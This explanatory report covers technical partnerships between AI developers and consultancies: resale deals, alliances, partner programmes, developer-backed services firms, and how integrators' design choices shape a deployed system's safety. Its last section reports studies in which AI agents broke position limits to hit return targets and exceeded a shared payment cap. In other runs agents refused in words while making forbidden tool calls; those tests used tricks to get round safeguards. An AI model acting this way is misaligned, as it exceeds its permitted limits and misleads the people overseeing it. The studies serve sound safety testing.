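# Technical partnerships between AI developers and consultancies, and trust in the systems they deploy

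## What is a technical partnership between an AI developer and a consultancy?

In a technical partnership between an AI developer and a consultancy, the consultancy helps other organisations use the developer's models. A developer is a company that trains a general AI model and sells access to it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. A consultancy is a firm that clients pay for advice or for building systems; Accenture, McKinsey, Capgemini and the London company Faculty all do this work with AI. These partnerships exist because a general model isn't connected to a particular client's records, software or procedures, so a firm, called the integrator, has to connect it.

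Some consultancies also test models for safety, and clients may take a familiar firm's name on a project as a sign that the system is safe. The reliability of that sign depends on what the firm did, and the word "partnership" is too vague to make that clear.

### From the model to the person who asks the question

A public agency might hire a consultancy to build an assistant, based on a rented model, that advises people on welfare benefits. Four parties would then influence how the assistant works.

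The developer trains the model, uses further training to shape what it will refuse to do, and rents out access to it over the internet, usually charging by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Its staff know the model well but know very little about the agency's benefit rules.

The integrator then builds what is needed to turn the model into a usable service. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's models to answer questions from the British government's published guidance. The team prepares the guidance beforehand by filtering it to favour authoritative and current pages, removing anything that contains personal information, and dividing the pages into coherent sections. A router separates greetings, requests for advice and questions the guidance can answer, and each gets different treatment.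 A search step finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, and a weighting scheme ranks more current and relevant types of document higher. The model receives those passages with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model responds, and another checks its answer. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the user gets a partial answer.

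All of this is outside the model. A consultancy building the benefits assistant would face the same choices, and a poor choice, such as failing to remove an old page on income limits, could result in wrong answers to claimants however good the model was. The Government Digital Service did this work itself for GOV.UK Chat, so it is both integrator and deployer.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the finished system to use, in this case the agency. It decides who may use the assistant and for what, and where staff must check the output. Those decisions can matter a great deal, as they do in Maryland, which announced a partnership in November 2025 with Anthropic and with Percepta, a firm whose engineers build AI systems inside client organisations. According to *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, from the Office of the Governor, Anthropic would supply its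 Claude models and help design new tools, including a virtual assistant for residents applying for benefits. Percepta's engineers would work with agency teams to put the technology into service, and a large part of their work would involve permits and licences.

By March 2026, Maryland's information technology secretary, Katie Savage, was describing a more cautious approach. She told a columnist at The Banner, a local news outlet, about a chatbot for state workers and about keeping a human in the loop for benefits. The state had relaunched its public benefits portal without an AI assistant because there was not yet "a comfort level" with one. Such choices matter a good deal for safety, since a caseworker may catch an error that an applicant would act on.

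The end user is whoever types the question. With a benefits assistant, that could be the claimant or a caseworker. If it is the caseworker, the claimant is affected by the answer without using the tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls people in the claimant's position recipients. It also points out that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that arose earlier in the chain.

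Real chains are more complicated than this. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a benefits chatbot that Nava, a company that builds government services, made on a general model. Nava limited it to vetted sources, had it cite them, and set it to reply "I don't know the answer" or offer a link when a question fell outside its scope. A second firm, Amplifi, then added the chatbot to its own web tool for caseworkers, so two companies did the integrator's work. A company can also hold several roles at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a supplier of models and the deployer of a chatbot. It is therefore safer to identify a firm's role by its work on a given project than by the kind of firm it is.

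The contracts also do not have to follow the order of the work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes an arrangement, attractive to many companies, in which the client contracts directly with the supplier of the AI tools and the integrator has permission to work with those tools. The agency in the example would then have one agreement with the developer and another with the consultancy.

Standards bodies differ on how to classify system integrators. *Appendix A* from NIST, the US standards agency, places them among the people who deploy AI, whose tasks include piloting the system, checking that it works with older software and ensuring that it complies with regulation. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), separates providers, producers, customers, partners and subjects. A summary by the compliance firm Pivot Point Security (2025)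 puts integrators under "AI partner", alongside evaluators and auditors. The software industry's lobby group BSA (2025) wants policymakers to recognise integrators as a separate role, with duties in proportion to the changes they make and the risks they introduce. BSA's members have an obvious interest in how heavy those duties are, but its point is fair, because writing a page of instructions for a chatbot is very different from retraining the model.

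### OpenAI and Faculty, March 2023

An early example dates from 13 March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. Faculty (2023) announced that OpenAI had asked it to help clients deploy products including ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Faculty became OpenAI's first technical integration partner, and its only partner in Europe. Its task was to "evaluate, optimise and integrate" OpenAI's products.

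Faculty explains the three verbs on a page for prospective clients, *OPEN AI's FIRST INTEGRATION PARTNER FOR THE UK & EU*. Evaluating means helping a client work out if, how and when to use the technology, testing it safely, and deciding which uses to try first. Optimising means training and fine-tuning models for the client's purpose. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Integrating means connecting OpenAI's products to the client's own.

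The announcement named four clients. Faculty had worked with NHS England, using an OpenAI model to write synthetic doctor's notes for a study of the privacy risks in free-text records. The education company Elastik wanted automated marking and feedback on pupils' writing, and the medical publisher WebMD wanted summaries for its editors. The drug company Pharmanovia was still evaluating the models. All four praised the work or looked forward to it, but the announcement contained no test results.

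Zack Kass, an OpenAI executive, said the company chose Faculty because the firm understood the technology and had the experience to see it implemented "successfully and safely". Kass was in charge of sales, partnerships and customer success, according to the International Bar Association's *Paris 2023 Keynote Speaker* (2023), so this was a commercial judgement as well as a technical one. OpenAI's reason for wanting a partner in the first place probably has more to do with numbers.

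Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Tiny Army vs Meta-Google's Dream Team* put OpenAI's whole workforce at about 375. Maggie Hott joined in early 2023 to build the sales operation for the business version of ChatGPT. In SaaStr's *Building Top-Performing Sales Orgs*, she recalls that fewer than ten people worked in sales and customer support, including six account directors and one "technical success partner". Aliisa Rosenthal, the head of sales, remembers a larger group. She told Goldman in *OpenAI sales leader says we see ourselves as AGI sherpas* that there were about 15 people when she arrived in 2022 and probably 30 when ChatGPT launched. The two may be counting different teams. Either way, the team was very small relative to demand. Sales enquiries rose from 30 a week to 10,000 after the launch, Rosenthal said in SaaStr's *ChatGPT growth and how AI is changing the way we work*.

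OpenAI had already tried doing the hands-on work itself. In the same talk, Rosenthal described an earlier model in which customers bought a licence and met OpenAI's staff weekly to work through problems. The company ran out of staff hours to sell. It also had no office outside the United States at the time of the Faculty agreement. It announced its first, in London, three months later, on 28 June (OpenAI, 2023). Faculty already had engineers in London and clients in the health service, so OpenAI did not have to recruit either.

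A shortage of staff cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the partnerships have continued since it ended. By April 2026 OpenAI employed around 200 people in London, some in sales and customer support, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Yet the alliances that developers formed with consultancies in 2025 and 2026 are far larger than the Faculty agreement. Developers also sometimes work without a consultancy. Anthropic's own engineers are working alongside British civil servants on an assistant for job seekers, with the aim that the government can later maintain it alone.

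### Selling, building and testing

Faculty's record also shows that "partnership" covers different kinds of work. One is selling and advising, in which a consultancy finds clients, tells them what the technology could do for them and helps them choose where to start. Faculty offered a paid planning service for generative AI, one step of which took a week and ended in a deployment plan. It advertised the service with Kass's endorsement and Faculty's standing as OpenAI's first technical partner. No system exists at this stage, but the advice still matters for safety because an honest adviser will sometimes have to tell a client not to use the product.

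In the benefits example, the integrator builds the client's system, as Faculty was doing for Elastik. The result is a working system for one client, who can judge it by whether it does the job.

When a consultancy tests the developer's model, it wants to know what the model can do, or what someone could get it to do, whichever client ends up using it. Faculty's *AI Safety & Governance* presents the firm as one that leading labs and governments trust to evaluate frontier models, the most capable models. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI asks teams it trusts, "like Faculty", to help establish that its models meet the safety standards OpenAI has set. OpenAI therefore chose both the tester and the standard. The same page advertises safety services to businesses that deploy AI.

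The terms used for these partnerships make it easy to confuse different jobs. In the March 2023 agreement, "evaluate" mostly meant judging whether a product suited a client's purpose. On Faculty's safety page, it means examining the model itself, so the statement that Faculty "evaluates OpenAI's models" could reasonably mean either. The international standard's term "AI partner" is also ambiguous because it covers both firms that build systems and firms that audit them. An auditor is of little use unless it is willing to say that deployment should stop, but a builder generally earns more when deployment goes ahead. Like Faculty, Accenture has both kinds of role. It sells AI deployments to its clients and has also had a role as an evaluator inside Anthropic since September 2026.

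### Trust and trustworthiness, model and system

Trust is how far people rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how far the system deserves it. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, quotes the international standard's definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". On that definition, a system must work well and somebody must be able to check that it does. Expectations also vary by role. NIST notes in its risk management framework that a developer may see the characteristics of a trustworthy system differently from the deployer. The agency in the example might be content with fewer phone calls, while the claimant needs the right answer about her rent.

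A persuasive salesperson can increase a buyer's trust in an AI system without anyone making the system more trustworthy. Rosenthal told Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC*, that almost half of an AI sale consists of making buyers comfortable with questions such as "Can I trust the system?"

Trust can also lag behind a tool's usefulness. Nava ran a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot's responses improved the caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. In a separate 14-week pilot, only about 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and use declined over time. Use is a rough measure of trust, since it also depended on training and the type of service at each site. Two of the paper's six authors work for Nava.

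Trusting a model is different from trusting the system it is deployed in. Model safety concerns how the model behaves wherever it runs, such as whether it will help someone plan an attack. The safety of a deployed system also depends on the model's instructions, data, tools, permissions and human checks. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that many evaluations test only the model, or test the finished application without examining its parts, and so miss how the parts interact.

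They illustrate this with an imagined workplace support chatbot. An employee types that he is feeling overwhelmed. The system fetches his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then receives the crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply to fit it. A moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file. The language model followed its instructions, and testing it alone would not have found the fault.

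*AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that poor communication between organisations lets a flaw in one model update affect countless products that depend on it. An agency could therefore test its benefits assistant thoroughly in spring and, without changing anything itself, be running a different system by autumn because the underlying model was updated.

The Maryland announcements don't distinguish between the two kinds of safety. Both the governor's office and Anthropic wrote, in nearly identical words, that the company's commitment to responsible AI, including its safety testing, makes Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive government work. The testing is a reason for some confidence in Claude, but it cannot show whether a benefits assistant in Maryland would quote the right income limit, or whether a caseworker would notice a wrong one.

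A consultancy's name and reassurances can raise trust in a system without improving it, and its engineering can make the deployed system safer or more dangerous than the model inside it. If the consultancy has also tested the developer's model, the client needs to know whether anyone has tested the finished system before relying on that result.

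## How are the deals structured, and what does each side gain?

OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Faculty paired a developer with a fairly small consultancy. Developers now also let cloud companies resell their models, form alliances with the largest consultancies, run partner programmes for firms of all sizes, and invest in services companies. These arrangements differ in who pays whom, and therefore in how much an adviser gains when its client agrees to buy.

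### Resale

A reseller signs its own contract with the client to sell access to a developer's model. It normally keeps a share of what the client pays and passes the rest to the developer. The largest resellers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage. Many organisations already have a contract with one of them, so they can buy a model there without negotiating another contract.

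Anthropic (2025) advertised Claude as the only frontier model available on all three leading clouds, those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These relationships are not exclusive. Google develops the rival Gemini models, and Amazon's customers can also choose OpenAI's models.

Anthropic also pays the same three companies to rent their computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts the amount Anthropic owes them at $269 billion or more. The $16.3 billion is for the first half of 2026, so the debt equals about eight years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic's revenue is growing, but the company still has a strong reason to want clients to use Claude more. The cloud companies also gain from extra usage, because they sell Claude and supply the computing power it runs on.

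Smaller technology suppliers also want to resell the models. For *How Solution Providers Are 'Exploring' OpenAI And Anthropic Partnerships*, Haranas (2026) spoke to SHI International, one of the world's largest solution providers. In September 2026, SHI and similar firms were still finding out what incentives the developers would offer and how much the two sides would sell together.

An agency that bought the model for its benefits assistant from a reseller would still need an integrator, because a reseller doesn't have to do any work on the client's system.

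### Alliances with the large consultancies

In an alliance, the consultancy sets up a team devoted to one developer's products, and the developer gives that team help that ordinary customers do not get. Anthropic made such an agreement with Accenture in December 2025. OpenAI followed with four consultancies in February 2026, and *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (OpenAI, 2026) outlines the terms. Google DeepMind's version was announced two months later in *Partnering with industry leaders to accelerate AI transformation* (Thacker, 2026).

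| Alliance | Consultancies | What the consultancies put in | What the developer puts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture Anthropic Business Group | Accenture | A dedicated practice; about 30,000 staff to train on Claude; part of the cost of a joint design centre | Models; methods for regulated industries; part of the cost of the centre |
| OpenAI's Frontier Alliances | Accenture, BCG, Capgemini, McKinsey | Dedicated practice groups; teams with OpenAI certificates | Technical resources; insight into product plans; access to product and research teams; engineers on joint projects |
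| Google DeepMind's partnerships | Accenture, Bain & Company, BCG, Deloitte, McKinsey | Feedback on new models; joint work on difficult customer projects | Early access to models; work with its technical staff; meetings between its leaders and customers' boards |

Accenture is a large customer of Anthropic as well as its partner. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the company's largest deployment ever. The first joint product is for chief information officers who want their own engineers to use Claude Code. It includes a framework for measuring productivity gains, so the two firms selling the tool also supply the method for judging whether it was worth buying.

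OpenAI's alliances centre on Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting in other software. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that the consultancies will help to sell Frontier as well as implement it. BCG and McKinsey mostly advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also connect the platform to the client's data and software.

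OpenAI partnered with the consultancies because they already had deep relationships with large companies, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*. At the time, businesses supplied about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and its finance chief expected that share to approach 50% by the end of the year.

Google DeepMind filed its announcement under "Responsibility & Safety", although the three benefits it describes are industry products, early access to models, and contact with its leaders. Early access could help safety if consultancies found faults before release, but Thacker writes only that their feedback will help refine the models for customers, which is different from safety testing.

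In all these alliances, the client normally pays the consultancy for its work and the developer or a cloud company for use of the model. The terms between developer and consultancy are much less clear. None of the three announcements gives a fee, a revenue share, a minimum purchase or a sales target. They don't mention exclusivity either, and in practice there is none. Accenture belongs to all three alliances, and Quinn points out in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four of OpenAI's allies had already made deals with its rivals.

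### Partner programmes

Alliances suit a few very large firms. Developers have opened programmes for the rest, with published levels, training courses and certifications. Anthropic started its Claude Partner Network in March 2026 with $100 million. By late August it had issued about 85,000 certifications across some 2,000 companies, Haranas reports, though one person may hold several.

OpenAI's Partner Network opened in July with $150 million and a goal of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. It has three tiers, and firms move up based on sales performance, technical capability, joint selling and deployment experience (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*). OpenAI is also testing a scheme to bring its top partners closer to its own engineers.

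The programme's leader, Colleen Kapase, told Haranas that OpenAI puts the quality of its partner firms ahead of their number. But the goal for consultants is a quantity, and a large one to reach in half a year. The tiers also reward sales as well as skill, so a firm that showed good judgement by talking several clients out of unsuitable projects could still fall behind a competitor that sold more.

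In these programmes, some of the money goes from the developer to its partners, as investment in training and sales support. Haranas gives the totals but not how much each firm receives. Member firms can also join a rival developer's programme. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions sells AI services on Amazon's cloud, thinks it would be short-sighted to bet on OpenAI or Anthropic alone, because customers will choose both.

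### Services companies that developers back

In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company that would do the integrator's work. Until then, developers had mostly relied on independent firms or a limited number of their own engineers for this work.

Anthropic's partners were the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The founding announcement, which Goldman Sachs (2026) published on 4 May, describes a standalone company with Anthropic engineers working within its team. The company would serve mid-size businesses, starting with some that are independent and some that the investors already own.

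The investors committed about $1.5 billion, according to *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The best available breakdown is in Particle.news' *Anthropic and Wall Street Backers Launch $1.5 Billion AI Services Venture*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each put in about $300 million, and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. If ownership were proportional to investment, Anthropic would hold roughly a fifth. The founders have not announced their shares, and Anthropic's may be larger or smaller because a developer can also offer its engineers' work and its name when negotiating.

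The venture entered the business on 21 May by buying Fractional AI, a San Francisco consultancy that built AI systems for companies. Fractional had been OpenAI's partner for 11 months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026), citing people familiar with the deal, reports that the acquisition would end that partnership. In July the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic. Fractional's founders run it, and their team and engineers from Anthropic form its core, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ode had roughly 100 engineers when it bought Casper, its second consultancy, in August for an undisclosed price. Casper specialises in putting Claude into software that a client's staff already use.

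Anthropic reportedly plans something similar in Europe. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic and Hg, a London private equity firm, will back an independent consultancy with offices in London and Berlin. It would mainly serve companies that sell software to businesses, but would also work with companies that Hg owns. Anthropic would pay its share from its own funds. The report relies on unnamed sources, and both firms declined to comment. In late October the consultancy was still at the planning stage and was due to launch by the end of 2026.

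OpenAI's counterpart is bigger, and it is clearer who controls it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 11 May that it would own most of the OpenAI Deployment Company and control it. The company started with more than $4 billion from 19 investors and partners, led by the private equity firm TPG. The 15 that OpenAI named include three consultancies, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. Goldman Sachs is also among the 15, so it has money in both developers' ventures.

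The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) calls the company a $10 billion vehicle, which may refer to its valuation. It also reports that investors are guaranteed a return of 17.5% a year for five years. If that compounds, $100 would grow to about $224. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a guarantee.

The Deployment Company has also grown by buying consultancies. The first was Tomoro, which brought about 150 engineers and deployment specialists and had clients such as Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company agreed in July to buy a second firm, Northslope. The Deployment Company was still choosing its first clients that month, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司* (赵), a Chinese summary of another Wall Street Journal report.

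### Forward-deployed engineers

These companies mainly sell the time of forward-deployed engineers, who work for the developer or a company it backs but spend the project inside the client's organisation, building the client's system. Lichtenberg traces the model to the data company Palantir. Accenture has also begun to use the title for its own staff, so a client may need to ask who employs the engineer.

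According to OpenAI, a typical project at the Deployment Company starts with engineers studying where AI could bring the client the most value. The client's managers then help choose a few tasks to start with, and the engineers design, build, test and launch a system for each, connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. In OpenAI's own engineering programme, a client team usually gets one to five such engineers for a few months to several years, according to 赵. Some of those engineers are moving temporarily to the Deployment Company.

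One plausible reason to want the developer's own people on a project is that they may know ways of using the model that the client's team would take much longer to find. At the Spanish bank BBVA, for example, staff had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which a second group of agents checks the output of the first. The bank's head of risk transformation says accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, though BBVA is also an investor in the Deployment Company.

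### Why both sides want more usage

These deals extend a developer's reach, as the Faculty agreement did for OpenAI. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said at the launch of the venture that demand for Claude was outpacing any single way of delivering it. Once a system is running, the developer earns money each time the client's staff or customers use it, including after the consultants have left.

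A consultancy earns most of its money from project work. A client that adopts agents across ten departments needs more integration, training and maintenance than one that tries a chatbot in a single office. More usage therefore tends to benefit both sides, even where the consultancy receives no share of the developer's revenue. Alliance members also learn about models and product plans early, which helps them win work over competitors that lack this knowledge.

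Consultancies have good reason to avoid building bad systems. They depend on repeat business, and OpenAI sought them out because large companies already trusted them. A firm would lose that trust after a public failure. But the consultancy and the developer can still make money from a project that earns the client nothing and that the client should never have started, or should have kept much smaller. The project's faults may also take years to show.

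Changing how clients pay could ease that. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported in November 2026 that Ode wants its fees to depend on outcomes, while the developers' ventures in general were still working out what to charge. Under such a contract, Ode would lose money on a system that did not work. Much would depend on which results the contract counted. If an agency paid for its benefits assistant by the number of phone calls it saved, a claimant who got a wrong answer and gave up would count as a success.

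The service ventures have also put developers in competition with their own partners. Companies spend about six dollars on services for every dollar on software, Lichtenberg writes, which helps explain why a developer would want some of that business. Stanciuc names Accenture and the four big accounting firms among the ventures' rivals. Rao insists that the large integrators remain central to how Claude reaches big companies, and the ventures' focus on mid-size clients does limit the overlap. McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company have invested in OpenAI's venture, so they stand to gain something even when it wins work they might have had.

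### Does serving several developers make an adviser neutral?

Consultancies have a good argument for working with competing AI developers. A firm that can build with Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's models loses little when a client prefers one of them, and it can match the model to the task. Jay Modh, who runs the technology firm Intuitive.ai, told Haranas that Anthropic's models are good at financial modelling and insurance and OpenAI's at conversation. A firm with only one supplier would have to recommend that supplier for all three kinds of work.

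The argument is strongest for the choice between developers, but even there it has limits. Accenture as a whole may not mind which model a client picks, but its Anthropic group has its own staff and sales plans. A client whose first meeting is with that group will probably hear about Claude. A firm that has trained thousands of people on one product also wants to keep them busy. If the developer's partner programme promotes firms based on sales, the firm has a further reason to concentrate its sales with that developer until it reaches the next tier.

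Kahn describes an older version of the same problem. The four firms in OpenAI's alliances also help to sell software from companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, which Frontier could displace. On some projects, their advice will lose one supplier or another a sale. That is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a partner isn't bound to protect every supplier's product. But the firms may still recommend the newer product because it brings them more work, rather than because it suits the client.

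Working with many developers does not make a firm neutral about whether a client should use AI at all. Every one of its partners gains if the client goes ahead, and none gains if the client improves its ordinary search page or hires two more caseworkers instead. For the agency with the benefits assistant, whether to use AI is probably a more important decision than which developer to choose. Good evidence of neutrality would be a record of how often a firm had advised clients to wait, to use something simpler or to stop. The alliance announcements include no such record. They describe moving clients from trials to full deployment and leave out trials that end in a sensible decision not to proceed.

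### When the developer owns part of the adviser

A consultancy part-owned by a developer is no longer indifferent to whose models it uses. Ode calls its approach "Claude-first", using Anthropic's models where they fit and rivals' models where they do not, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. Ode's staff judge the fit, and when they choose Claude, Anthropic gains both as a part-owner of Ode and as the supplier of the model. Fractional AI's break with OpenAI shows how quickly such a deal can narrow a consultancy's options. Before May, Fractional AI's clients had an adviser with no developer among its owners.

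A client may still have good reasons to choose Ode. Its engineers work closely with Anthropic's research and product teams, and the founders say they design systems to keep pace as the models change. An outside integrator might not learn of a change until a client's system started to behave differently. Ode's bias is also easy to see because the company's name includes Anthropic's. Clients would not expect Ode to compare suppliers impartially, and a careful client can get that comparison elsewhere before signing.

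McKinsey is one of the consultancies that invested in the Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls. It also advises clients on AI strategy and is a partner of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its stake gives it a reason to favour OpenAI, which a general claim to work with everybody would hide. The stake may be trivial compared with McKinsey's fees, and the consultants on a given project may never think about it. But OpenAI has not said how much McKinsey invested, and clients have no obvious way to tell how strong the incentive is.

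Private equity firms that invest in these ventures may also own the clients. These firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and later sell them, and they usually have a strong say in how the companies are run. When a business that Blackstone owns hires Ode, Blackstone has an interest in both the buyer and the seller. The Next Web describes the investors' companies as a captive sales channel for OpenAI's venture. A manager in such a company who doubts the project may have to argue with an owner who profits from it.

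The owner's interests are mixed, however. Blackstone manages more than $1.3 trillion, and its reported $300 million investment in Ode is about 0.02 per cent of that. Damage to the companies it owns could easily cost it more than Ode would ever earn from them, so it has good reason to care whether the systems save money. It has less reason to notice harm to others, such as a customer whom a faulty system wrongly denies a loan.

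## What does an integrator change between the model and the working system?

When OpenAI announced its alliances with the large consultancies, it argued that companies are held back less by the intelligence of the models than by how they build and run agents. It gave the example of an agent that resolves a customer's problem from start to finish, looking up the customer's records, checking company policy, filing the update and passing the case to a person only when necessary. When a consultancy delivers such a project as the integrator, it makes most of the decisions about which records the agent can open, what it may file and when it needs a person, or advises the client on them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such decisions can greatly change the behaviour of the same model.

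### Choosing the use and the model

An integrator usually starts by helping the client decide what the system is for. A benefits agency could have its assistant answer questions from the public, draft replies for caseworkers, or change entries in claimants' files. A caseworker who reads a bad draft can discard it, but a wrong entry in a file might stop someone's payments before anyone notices. Choosing a modest use is therefore one of the cheapest safety measures, though it also means a smaller contract for the integrator.

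The integrator also has to choose a model. Developers publish safety results for their models, but these come mostly from tests that put questions directly to the model, and the scores may not hold once the integrator puts it inside other software. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared six leading models answering directly and through three kinds of surrounding software, using 60,112 scored answers on bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three kinds of software lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points.

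Part of that drop came from the test itself, because splitting the questions left most of the copies without the multiple-choice options. The average also hid large differences between models. On sycophancy, the splitting software made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An integrator could therefore pick the model with the better published score and end up with the worse system. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. To plan one, the integrator needs the developer to disclose exactly which version it tested, the test conditions, and the model's known weaknesses.

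### Writing the standing instructions

Standing instructions are text that the finished system sends to the model with every request, usually without the user seeing it. In the benefits assistant, they might require the model to answer only from official guidance, refer anyone facing eviction to a caseworker, and say when the guidance doesn't cover a question.

A few sentences in a model's standing instructions can make a large difference to its behaviour. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools for reaching sensitive records in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They then made requests that the rules forbade, often using known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. One version of the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, and another encouraged it to use its tools proactively. The table shows the percentage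 of runs in which the model did not attempt anything forbidden.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to check authorisation | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Telling the model to check helped in every case. It helped GPT-5.2 most, but that model still attempted something forbidden in about a quarter of runs. Under neutral instructions, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. Those runs count as safe here, but an assistant that rarely uses its tools could be useless, so Claude's lead is less impressive. Encouraging tool use made five of the six models worse, and an integrator could easily add such an instruction to try to make a system more helpful.

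A goal in a model's instructions can lead it to break rules even when nobody asks it to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic settings, one of which gave the agent a target for investment returns and a limit on the size of a position. Two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of runs, and two more did so in over 30%. All eight refused when a user explicitly asked them to break it, so a tester who only made such requests would have passed them all. An agency that gave its assistant a target for closing cases quickly would need to test whether the assistant cut corners to meet it.

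The developer can help here by documenting how its model weighs standing instructions against a user's request, and which wordings it has found reliable.

### Connecting the documents

Retrieval is the step in which a system such as GOV.UK Chat finds relevant passages for the model. The integrator chooses the documents, decides who may see each one, and sets the rules for removing old ones. Good retrieval keeps answers current and lets users check them against a source.

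An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that retrieving documents can make a model less safe even when the documents are harmless. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions without retrieval and to 7.9% with retrieved documents that were labelled safe. However, the labelling software was not very accurate, so some of those documents may have contained harmful material.

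Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models in four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random harmless articles. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the questions correctly with no documents, 41.3% with the article containing the answer, 4.3% with related articles, and 0.3% with random ones. Related articles made little difference to how often most of the models gave harmful answers, but Qwen-2.5-7B gave more of them. The 2025 finding therefore seems to depend on the model. For all five models, a document that contained the harmful answer was the greater danger.

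Commercial models have the same problem to some degree. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gave a retrieval tool to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all now some way behind the best models. The models called the tool for 21% to 44% of harmful requests. After such a call, 37% to 78% of their responses were harmful.

An agency that deploys a benefits assistant has less to fear from questions about explosives, which few people will ask, than from an outdated page on income limits or a search step that shows a claimant an internal memo on fraud investigations. Careful selection of documents helps with both problems, and the search step can also check each user's access rights before it returns anything. A company that connects a model to an archive of chemical research also has to worry about harmful questions, and should ask the developer for results from safety tests that included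 retrieved documents.

### Granting tools and permissions

A tool is a function in other software that the model can call, such as one that looks up a claim or sends a letter. The integrator decides which tools the system gets, whose authority it acts under, and which actions need a person's approval. To make these decisions, the integrator needs an accurate account from the developer of how the model chooses and calls tools.

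Narrow permissions are probably the most dependable safeguard an integrator has, because they work whatever the model attempts. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran their test with software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but personal data appeared in their replies less often, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers wrote the blocking software themselves, so they had an interest in its success, but one would expect blocking the calls to reduce disclosures even if the models kept attempting them.

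They also found 219 runs in which a model refused in its reply but made the forbidden call anyway, even though its instructions told it to check for authorisation. Anyone who tested the system by reading only its replies would have counted those runs as successes. An integrator therefore has to test what an agent does as well as what it writes.

Limits on individual actions can fail to control their combined effect. *EAIR* (2026) simulated a customer service operation in which several agents could pay compensation. Each agent could approve up to $20, and the whole operation had a cap of $40 a quarter. The agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs across ten models, and in 47 of those runs every payment was within the individual agent's limit. The agents could look up the shared cap but often failed to apply it to the next payment. An integrator could prevent this by having the payment system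 keep a running total and refuse any payment that would exceed the cap.

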